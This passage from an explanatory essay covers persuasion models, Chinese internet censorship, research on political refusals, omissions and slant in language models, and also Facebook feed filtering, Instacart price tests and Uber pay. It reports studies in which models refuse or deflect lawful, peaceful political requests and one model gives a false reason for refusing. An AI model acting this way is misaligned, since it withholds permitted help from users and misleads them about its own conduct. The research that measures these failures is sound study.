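A sender may also need to convince only some of the people involved. *Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) describes a chief executive who wants to hire a candidate and needs two votes from a board of three. The candidate is good with probability 1/3, and each member votes yes if they believe the candidate is good with probability at least 1/2. If the candidate is bad, then with probability 3/4 the executive sends two members a favourable report and the third an unfavourable one. Overall, the candidate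 is hired with probability 5/6. If two members show each other their reports, the executive's best option is to send all three the same report, which succeeds with probability 2/3.

Even full sharing among the members would not push the figure below 2/3, twice the chance that the candidate is good. In larger groups, Kerman and Tenev find, many connections between voters do the sender no harm and a few even help. A voter who sees everyone's messages is a much bigger obstacle because she is so hard to persuade. Among couriers, that could be a union representative who collects screenshots from everybody, but Ines has no such person to turn to.

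### When the company has not promised anything

The 60 per cent depends on commitment, a known rule and a correct prior, and Ines's real situation may lack all three.

Some senders really are committed. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, and that researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. Ines's company has made no comparable promise. If it can choose the message after checking whether the pay is fair, it will always display "fair", so a careful courier will ignore the panel and leave. An employer facing careful workers therefore has some reason to commit itself, for instance by hiring an outside auditor.

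Persuasion may require only limited commitment from the sender. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) divide commitment into three parts: the receiver knows what information the sender gathers, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot fake it. They keep only the third. Their sender can secretly run several studies and show the most flattering one, and the receiver does not know how many there were.

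In their example, a product is good with probability 0.5, and a customer buys if evidence raises that probability to at least 0.75. Suppose that after each study there is an even chance that the seller can run another. The seller uses a study that always comes out positive for a good product and does so one time in five for a bad one. Taken alone, a positive result would raise the probability that the product is good to 0.83. The customer allows for unfavourable results that the seller may be hiding, puts the probability at 0.75 instead, and still buys. The seller makes the sale two times in three, the same rate as with full commitment.

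This result holds whenever the seller can always run at least one study and the customer can respond to unexpected evidence in some way that is no better for the seller than the actions it was aiming for. A rule against forging evidence therefore leaves the seller a good deal of room to select evidence. The customer here knows how likely hidden studies are, but one who thinks she has seen the only study will assign a probability of 0.83 and be too confident.

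Ines is harmed more by not knowing the rule than by a lack of commitment. If she believes the panel follows the 3/7 rule when it in fact always reads "fair", she will stay every time, believing the probability is 0.5 when it is actually 0.3. Her arithmetic is correct, but it starts from the wrong rule. She could discover the error only from a record of many such panels, because 40 per cent of them should read "unfair" under the 3/7 rule. People using AI systems often don't notice that anyone is steering them, so they are unlikely to know the rule.

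*Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) examines a receiver who misjudges how often his interests and the sender's coincide. If he overestimates this, the sender can send the wrong message more often and still be believed. If he underestimates it, he gains at the sender's expense. In the pay example, a courier who starts at 0.4 when the true figure is 0.3 allows the company to raise its rate of wrong messages from 3/7 to 2/3, and it keeps her 77 per cent of the time. One who starts at 0.2 limits that rate to 1/4, and the company keeps her 48 per cent of the time. A courier who starts at 0.5 stays without any message, so the company may gain more from general goodwill than from any panel.

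Careful people can also learn from silence. If a company could easily prove that its pay was fair and has not done so, Ines should suspect that it isn't. Economists have argued for decades that, in theory, such suspicion forces senders to reveal nearly everything, but it works less well in the laboratory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good news and held back bad news, and that many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a courier who never learns what the others earned does not get.

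In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested the prosecutor example, along with games in which senders had less commitment or could conceal the truth but not lie about it. Receivers gave more weight to a sender's announced rule when it was more binding, as they should. With more commitment, senders who could lie conveyed more information and senders who could only conceal conveyed less, as the theory implies. The theory also implies that the two kinds of sender convey equal amounts under full commitment, but those who could not lie conveyed more. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment.

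These results moderately support the model, but the experimenters showed each receiver the rule the sender had chosen, and no one has shown Ines such a rule. Fréchette and colleagues also cite several earlier experiments without commitment in which receivers trusted senders too much. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

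### Possibilities she has never thought of

So far Ines has known which explanations were possible. Now suppose the company sets a separate price for each courier, and she has never thought of this. Bayes' formula multiplies by the prior, so an explanation with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever she sees. She will divide all her belief among the explanations she does have, such as low demand and bad luck, and each low offer may make her surer that demand is low.

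Ines has no opinion on individual pricing, so even "probability zero" misdescribes her. Someone who gives it no chance has considered it and would bet against it.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proved that the usual models of knowledge cannot represent someone who is unaware of a possibility. Its everyday example is a man who contracts to have a house built and does not foresee that city rules may forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know about the rules, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

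A standard model lists the possible states of the world, and a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues require unawareness to have three properties. First, if Ines is unaware of individual pricing, she doesn't know that it is happening, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know. Second, she can never know that individual pricing is the particular thing she is unaware of. Third, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

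These modest requirements lead to a contradiction. Call the statement "Ines is unaware of individual pricing" N. She is unaware of N, so she does not know that she doesn't know N. But she can never know N, so "Ines doesn't know N" is true in every state. A standard model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, so she must also know that she doesn't know N. The requirements can therefore hold only if she is never unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues show that weakening the assumption helps little. Even if she need only recognise trivial truths about matters she is aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains", being unaware of one thing makes her unaware of everything and leaves her knowing nothing.

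They trace the trouble to the list of states, which serves both as the economist's description of the world and as Ines's. Hers should be shorter. (The proof is sound, but it depends on those three requirements, and a looser notion of awareness might still fit a standard model.)

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) gives people separate lists of possibilities, using many sets of states ordered by how much each can describe. The company's set might have four states, which combine high or low demand with individual or uniform prices. Ines's set covers only demand, so "low demand, individual prices" and "low demand, uniform prices" both become "low demand". In her set, the statement that the company prices couriers individually is neither true nor false. She can still reason perfectly well within that set, and when she knows something, she knows that she knows it.

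The model can also describe what one person thinks another is unaware of. Heifetz and colleagues give the example of a firm being sold. The owner knows a lawsuit may be coming but has never thought of an innovation that could raise the firm's value, while the buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Economists had shown that rational people who share a prior should not trade merely because they have different information, since the seller's eagerness should warn the buyer. In this example, both can be rational and still trade because neither can imagine what the other has in mind.

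In this model, a person is aware of a claim exactly when she is aware of its denial. If Ines's company posted a notice reading "We never set individual prices", the notice would give her the idea that prices could be set individually. A company that wants couriers to believe something false about a question they are already asking has to send them messages, and Bayes' theorem limits what those messages can do. If the couriers have never thought of the question, the company does better to say nothing.

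Whether anyone else will tell Ines about individual pricing depends on who gains from her knowing. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich, 2025) studies a buyer who offers contracts to suppliers without knowing their costs. If the buyer has overlooked only the possibility of high-cost suppliers, all the high-cost suppliers will tell her they exist, because otherwise no contract will cover them. If she has overlooked only low-cost suppliers, nobody will tell her. Ines's company gains if she doesn't think of individual pricing, so she is more likely to hear of it from a courier who wants others to join in refusing low offers, or from a union looking for members.

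## Withholding information, from blocked websites to AI models

Governments, like Ines's company, often do better when they don't draw attention to what they hide. In September 2014 the Chinese government blocked Instagram, and demand rose for software that bypasses such blocks. People who used it then visited Twitter and other blocked sites for the first time. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts documented this episode, and *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) cites it to show that conspicuous censorship can backfire.

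Blocking Instagram gave people a new reason to get around censorship. They had used the app every day and wanted it back, whereas people don't miss a foreign newspaper they have never read. The software that restored Instagram also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. A similar effect occurred on a smaller scale in April 2016, when the government blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders. A group of students in Chen and Yang's experiment noticed the block and spent significantly more time on the magazine afterwards.

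### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship: fear, friction and flooding. Censors use fear when they threaten to punish people for spreading or reading something. They use friction when they make information slower, more expensive or more tedious to reach, and flooding when they publish so much other material that people overlook it. Only fear works by making people aware of it. A page that loads slowly looks like a bad connection, and a story far down the search results looks unimportant, so people can give up without suspecting that anyone wanted them to.

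Friction can make censorship effective even when it is porous. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Roberts's argument that making information harder to get can deter many people, even if determined ones still get through.

China's main system for blocking foreign websites, the Great Firewall, has run since 2003. During Chen and Yang's research it blocked nine of the world's twenty most popular news sites, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. More than a dozen tools could get past it, some free and others up to $25 a month, yet only about 1 to 8 per cent of the country's internet users regularly bought one. The government cut off some of these tools every March, during the annual session of the People's Congress, so it could evidently have blocked more of them during the rest of the year. Chen and Yang presume that it held back because businesses,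 especially foreign ones, relied on the tools. They also found that prosecutors had charged people with spreading blocked material widely but never merely for reading it, so the government deterred ordinary readers through inconvenience rather than fear of punishment.

### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang tested whether making it easier to get past China's firewall is enough to inform people. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, one of them among the most selective and liberal in China, and set aside the 331 who already used tools to get past the firewall. They randomly gave two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools. In a separate draw, they chose two-thirds of the students to receive encouragement to read foreign news, so some students got both access and encouragement, some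 got only one, and some got neither.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained how their coverage differed from that of the domestic press. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for each of four quiz questions. The answers took a couple of minutes to find through the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. The tool's server logged every foreign site that students visited, and surveys after six and eighteen months measured what they knew and thought. The final survey was completed by 1,372 students, and dropouts were spread evenly across the groups.

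Access alone had very little effect. Only 53 per cent of the students who received it activated the tool, despite six rounds of reminders. The rest had probably not just overlooked the message, because 86 per cent of the students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated it within a week. Active users who had received no encouragement spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news. About half of the 79 minutes went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang could not see what the students read on these four sites, but the time spent there did not rise when politically sensitive news broke.

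The newsletters made little difference either, so unfamiliarity with these outlets was not what kept students from reading them. The quizzes did increase reading, and the effect outlasted the payments. Over the remaining 14 months, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent more than five times as long on *The New York Times* as students with access alone, a difference of 4.4 minutes a week. That is roughly enough to skim one article every weekday. These students read most when the domestic press did not report an event. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, their reading time was 157 per cent above its average.

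By the end of the study, students with both access and encouragement could answer 0.9 more of seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had not reported. They did no better than the other students on events that Chinese media had covered. They were also more likely to have heard of protests in Hong Kong and elsewhere. Exaggeration doesn't explain this difference, since hardly anyone in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", a protest that the researchers had invented. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the other students, 21.1 per cent planned on graduate study abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among those with access and encouragement. They were no more likely to report taking part in protests.

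When all the students are ranked across these measures, the median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a noticeable but modest shift. The better-informed students did not become more accurate about everything. Encouraged students predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, about 317 points below the other students' forecast, which was closer to the actual figure of 3,307.

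### Why the students had not looked

More than 99 per cent of the students knew that China censors the internet, but they underestimated how much the censorship kept from them. Before the experiment, students who did not use circumvention tools gave a lower estimate than existing users of how much foreign coverage would add to a story they had already read in the domestic press. Students who were encouraged to read foreign coverage raised their estimate once they had read some, and they would then pay 34 per cent more for uncensored access, or about an extra dollar a month. Knowing about the censorship therefore did not make students want the withheld information, because they thought they already had most of what mattered. This is close to what Vogt and Haas call presumed knowledge.

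Fear is a less likely explanation, since a few dollars in quiz money was enough to get the students to read foreign news. Most of them also used the tool to watch pornography at least once, although they knew that it logged their browsing, but embarrassment is different from fear of the police. Chen and Yang cannot rule out that reading foreign news became a habit, or that the first visit took a one-time mental effort. The renewals after the free subscription ran out are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly 21 per cent of students with access alone paid to continue, compared with about 23 per cent of encouraged students. Those with access alone had hardly read any foreign news and presumably wanted Google and YouTube.

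Little of what the students learned reached anyone else. When one student in a room read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate without access was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Someone who has not heard of an event cannot ask about it, so the informed student has to bring it up. That may feel risky, and informed students also tended to assume, wrongly, that everyone else knew as much as they did. Three-quarters of the students who had bought such tools before the experiment had a roommate who also used one, compared with about a quarter of other students. Much of what they passed on therefore went to people who could have read it themselves.

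Chen and Yang used these figures to simulate how a whole campus would answer a two-choice question about the Panama Papers, where guessing alone would produce 50 per cent correct answers. Before the experiment, 65 per cent of students would have answered correctly. Free access for everyone would have raised this to 68 per cent, and adding the same encouragement would have raised it to 98 per cent, assuming that the government did not respond.

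A government whose citizens expect little from uncensored news can leave holes in its firewall without much risk, while a programme that only hands out tools to get past the firewall will probably disappoint its sponsors. But demand can change quickly once people try uncensored news and find it useful. The sample limits how widely these findings apply, since it consisted mostly of elite students reading one newspaper during two eventful years. Students from poorer, rural or less well-connected families generally learned more from the experiment, so the effect on other Chinese people might be larger, though those people might also be less curious.

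### Answers that chatbots withhold

Asking a chatbot takes seconds and requires no interest in foreign newspapers, so it removes much of the effort that China's firewall relies on to deter people. Any withholding then has to happen in the chatbot's answer. In 2023 the Chinese government issued rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

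In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia that the government had individually blocked. They asked almost every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

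When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even excluding refusals. Between 8 and 22 per cent of their responses missed the key facts completely, and DeepSeek had the highest rate. The range for the GPT models was 6 to 10 per cent.

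Pan and Xu sort these failed answers into three patterns. In refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as such, and added a reminder to obey the law. In avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. One reply about internet censorship said the government managed the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall. In fabrication, the model gives false information. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That answer may not result from censorship, because models also invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data, though past censorship may be why a person rarely appears there.

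The Chinese models might refuse more often because their developers trained them on different text, for different customers and with fewer resources, rather than because of the rules. Pan and Xu tested this in two ways. First, they asked the questions in English. If Chinese-language training text were responsible, the models should refuse less in English. They did, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Second, they compared the full set of questions with 30 less sensitive ones, on subjects that the government lets people discuss. A model that was weaker or more cautious should refuse both about as often. The Chinese models refused the less sensitive questions much less often, and the gap between the two countries' models narrowed.

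Together, these tests make general weakness an unlikely explanation. They are less good at separating a developer's deliberate restrictions from the effects of censored training data, because decades of deletion have removed text on the same sensitive subjects. A model whose training data contained nothing about a protest may answer "I do not know", which Pan and Xu counted as a refusal. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. This is consistent with the rules having an effect, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

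Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 somewhat newer models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They asked for information about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and looked for silent omissions as well as open refusals. Omissions are hard to measure because someone has to decide what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues used the other models as the standard. If at least 80 per cent of them mentioned that a person had committed a war crime, for example, the researchers counted a model's failure to mention it as an omission.

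By this measure, a low refusal rate can be misleading. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese political figures but left out a good deal about them. This finding is tentative because the models reached a consensus about crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, most of the models that set the standard were Western, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were generally short.

American models also refuse some political requests. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, eight of them American, in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about these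 five and 14 per cent of requests about the others. The researchers sent every request from Australia, where none of these laws applies.

Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests in both groups. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 16 per cent of the rest. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and none of the rest.

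The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Sympathy for the governments concerned is unlikely, because the models were less inclined to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones. When they advised against protesting, they often cited the danger to protesters. Local speech laws cannot fully explain the pattern either, since Taiwan protects free speech well and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Safety training that makes a model avoid anything politically risky could produce much of this pattern without any government asking for it. Whatever the cause, a Thai exile in Sydney who asks for a flyer about the king does not get one.

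### Help with organising

A petition shows people how many others have signed it. Where people hide their discontent, this may be one of the few ways they can learn that others share it. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors left much criticism of the government in place and concentrated on removing posts that could help people act together. Liu and colleagues asked whether AI models make the same distinction.

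They wrote 72 requests from ordinary citizens for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Half involved organising other people and the rest only expressed an opinion, and half supported the government while half opposed it. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government, which made 216 versions in all. The models were newer than most of those Pan and Xu tested, and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. Two were small open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the models so that anyone can run or retrain them.

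| Share of English requests refused | Chinese models | US models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86% | 23% | 37% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% | 22% |
| Set in an invented place | 29% | 0.3% | 22% |
| Organising others | 60% | 15% | 49% |
| Expressing an opinion | 33% | 0.5% | 6% |

Kimi, for example, supplied a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed to official channels instead. A generally timid model would have refused both, so this comparison reveals more than a simple difference between countries' models. (When Liu and colleagues did compare Chinese and American models directly, on a separate set of harmful requests, the result was inconclusive. The Chinese models seemed to single out political requests more, but the difference vanished without the two most permissive American models.)

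Chinese models refused more often when a request involved organising, even in support of the government: they refused 24 per cent of requests for pro-government opinions and 54 per cent of those for pro-government mobilisation. For non-political activities, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points. The models do seem to follow the censors' distinction between expressing opinions and organising, but imprecisely. They also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, though censors often tolerate such criticism because it tells officials about problems. The models can identify which requests involve organising. When Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of acting on them, three did so without objection and correctly labelled 95 per cent of such criticism as involving no organising.

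The models refused less openly in Chinese. They deflected 23 per cent of the political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English. For instance, they recommended official channels or qualified their help until little remained. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would have overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

Like Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues cannot say whether regulation caused any of this. American models also refused far more often when the setting was China, though at much lower rates. Liu and colleagues also could not tell whether the restrictions are in the models themselves or in filters that a company runs around its service. The difference matters to people outside China because a filter affects only that company's users, while a restriction inside an open-weight model remains in copies installed anywhere.

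### State media in the training data

A government can also affect what a chatbot tells people without authority over its developer. Much of a model's training text comes from the web, so a government that floods the web with its own writing also floods the training data, whether or not it means to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process in six studies, five of them about China.

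The researchers began with text they could attribute to the state: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long runs of the same wording. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. That is 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

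Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models correctly completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. Their training data probably included this wording.

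In the third study, the researchers retrained separate copies of Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta originally trained on relatively little Chinese text. Each copy was given scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but more weakly. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

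Retraining affected answers in Chinese most, which suggested that commercial models could be tested from outside by comparing their answers in different languages. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then had nine assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, but only about half the time for questions unrelated to China. When another AI model was the judge, the figure was 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet's answers and 88 per cent for Claude Opus's. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

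The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or answers in the local language were more critical. Most of the models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues report getting the same results when they repeated the phrase-completion, two-language and 37-country tests on the newest models available at publication.

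There is strong evidence that state-written text is in the training data and that such text can shift a small model. The evidence is weaker on how much of the slant in commercial models comes from that text. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, regardless of state scripts. In the retraining experiment, scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, which suggests that the scripts have some effect of their own, but a model that had hardly seen any Chinese may be unusually easy to sway. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations and base their argument on all six studies together.

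None of this required the Chinese government to instruct OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers want large amounts of free text, and state media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers have moved behind paywalls. State media also repeat the same phrases, which makes those phrases easy for a model to learn, and censorship removes much of the criticism that would otherwise offset them. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional but worry that governments will now pursue it deliberately. Osmonbekov (2026) likewise notes in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that neither Waight and colleagues nor the Oversight Board showed that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models. Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

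### What a user can notice

Suppose a student comes across the name Liu Xiaobo and wants to know who he was. The way the information is withheld affects how much she can tell about what she is missing.

| Form of withholding | What she sees | What could make her suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked page | An error message | Remembering that the site used to work |
| Friction | A slow page or a low search result | Trying another connection or search engine |
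| Refusal | An apology, perhaps with a reason | The refusal itself |
| Deflection | General advice or a change of subject | Realising that she still has no answer |
| Omission | A fluent but incomplete answer | A fuller account from somewhere else |
| Slant or fabrication | What looks like a complete answer | A different answer from another model or in another language |

A refusal at least shows her there is something to ask about. When Noels and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Liu, it apologised and said it could not answer. She might reasonably wonder why it will not discuss him when it will discuss almost anyone else.

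The reason a model gives for a refusal can mislead the user. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to produce a flyer about Turkey's president, explaining that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it produced all five flyers that the Oversight Board's researchers requested about Donald Trump, and all five about King Charles. A user who asked only about Turkey would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are generally unreliable, so a false reason can mislead users without being a deliberate cover story.

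Omissions and false answers do the most harm to people who know least. Anyone who has heard of Liu's Nobel Prize will know that the answer calling him a Japanese nuclear scientist is false, but the student may write it down. Pan and Xu make a similar point about censorship by chatbots: people who already know the facts often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, so the harm falls on those who ask because they want to learn.

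A slanted answer is harder still to catch, because it may contain nothing false and leave out nothing obvious. If she reads an article in the *People's Daily*, she knows who published it and can allow for that. When a chatbot gives her the same view in its own words, she can't see where it came from. In the persuasion model, this means she no longer knows what rule produced the message, so she can't work out how far to discount it. She may not even know whose model she is using, since many companies build their products on other developers' models.

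She could compare answers by asking a second model or putting the question in English. But each answer appears only on the screen of the person who asked, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts, as Liu and colleagues point out. Comparing languages may also stop working. Waight and colleagues note that developers could make a model's answers agree across languages, for instance by having it translate every question first. That would remove the visible difference between Chinese and English answers without necessarily removing the influence of state media on either.

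All these researchers tested models rather than the people who use them, so how often users notice that information is being withheld can only be inferred. Even users who notice may not look for it elsewhere. Nearly all the students in Chen and Yang's study knew about the firewall, but most of those who were given a free way around it still did not read the blocked news.

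## Feeds, prices and pay shown to one person at a time

Facebook's software chose which friends' posts each person saw in the News Feed on its home page, but the list looked complete. Most of the users whom Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015) did not know that Facebook left any posts out, whereas the students in Beijing knew that there was a firewall.

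People cannot tell from their own screens whether others see the same feed, price or pay offer.

### Friends who seemed to have gone quiet

Eslami and colleagues recruited 40 people around Champaign, Illinois, roughly matching the US population in age, gender, race and income. All but one used Facebook every day. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend had posted something all her friends could see, and whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 were sure it would. They attributed any missed posts to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

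The researchers then showed each person two columns. One contained everything the person's friends had posted over a period of up to a week, and the other contained only the posts Facebook had put in the feed. Many who had not known about the filter were astonished at how much longer the first column was. Eleven discovered they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven of them had assumed these friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Some had taken the silence personally. "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person," said one woman about a friend whose posts Facebook had hidden.

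She had drawn a false conclusion about her relationship with someone she knew, which could have happened without anyone at Facebook intending it. She had no reason to question the conclusion, because people do drift apart.

The 15 who already knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others. Seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything that hundreds of friends write, so the posts must be filtered. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. Those who knew opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the rest. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group, and could therefore see how many people each post had reached, knew about the filter. But people who had used Facebook for longer, or who had more posts hidden from them, were no more likely to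 know, which counts against the idea that users will work it out in time. With 40 people and no control group, the study can't show whether exploring the site leads people to discover the filter or discovering the filter leads them to explore the site.

Most participants did not stay angry, and just over half came to appreciate the filter. Much of what it hid was birthday wishes between friends. When asked to rearrange their feeds, participants moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different level of visibility but only 17 per cent of the posts.

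Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Of these, 83 per cent said they had changed how they used Facebook, for example by sorting posts by date or by "liking" a friend's posts to see more of them. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One participant felt less snubbed when a post got no response, because they now knew that many friends had probably never seen it. The woman who had misjudged her friendship stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

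The 62.5 per cent figure comes from one part of Illinois more than a decade ago, and many more people have probably heard of feed algorithms since. But even the participants who already knew about the filter said that the two columns gave them information they could not get from Facebook itself. Without that information, someone who knows that software chooses her feed can still misread a friend's silence.

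### The same eggs at five prices

A paper price tag in a shop shows every customer the same price. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports on tests in which shoppers compared prices on Instacart, a US grocery delivery app. Groundwork, a progressive think tank, ran the tests with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation.

In September 2025, volunteers joined video calls and opened Instacart at the same time. They all selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and took screenshots without buying anything. One group did this together in a conference room in Washington, in case location affected the prices, and got similar results. Across five Target and Safeway stores, 437 people took part and 193 sent in screenshots complete enough to use.

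Of the items, 74 per cent had more than one price. At one Washington Safeway, shoppers saw a dozen eggs on their phones for $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. In Seattle, 8 per cent of the shoppers could have bought the basket for $114.34, while others would have paid as much as $123.93. Sometimes only the apparent discount varied. Everyone in one test saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some people and as much as $5.59 for others.

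Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would lose roughly that much if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. If Instacart assigns prices at random and keeps reassigning them, the high and low prices will partly cancel out over a year. Who was overcharged is also unclear. Instacart replied that most customers see the "standard price". In Seattle, 62 per cent of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, so perhaps that was the standard price and the others were getting a discount.

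The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender or income. At the Target stores, they also found no link to how often people had used Instacart. The sample was too small to rule out a slight effect, but the result fits the company's account. When Instacart announced the end of the tests, it denied that they had ever used personal data or individual shopping behaviour. However, it had told the researchers that brands advertising on the app might use data on people's behaviour to decide who gets a discount.

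If prices were random, the tests were not personalisation, because they did not use data about people to treat them differently. But shoppers still could not tell what others were paying. Instacart advertised this to retailers as an advantage of its pricing software: "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

Instacart described the tests as short and limited to ten retailers. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged copying Target's public prices and adding its own charge. Later that December, Instacart ended all such tests, which it had offered to retailers since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Revealing the different prices had taken an hour on a video call that someone had to organise.

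### What a driver can learn about a fare

Uber used to pay its British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In early 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing, starting in London. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, and the app does not tell drivers what the passenger paid. Some drivers asked their passengers, a practice Uber has since banned. One driver who asked had earned £32 for a trip that cost the passenger £64.

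*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and including most of the fares. British law entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them. The campaign group Worker Info Exchange requested this data for its members, and the drivers gave theirs to the Oxford researchers.

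| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
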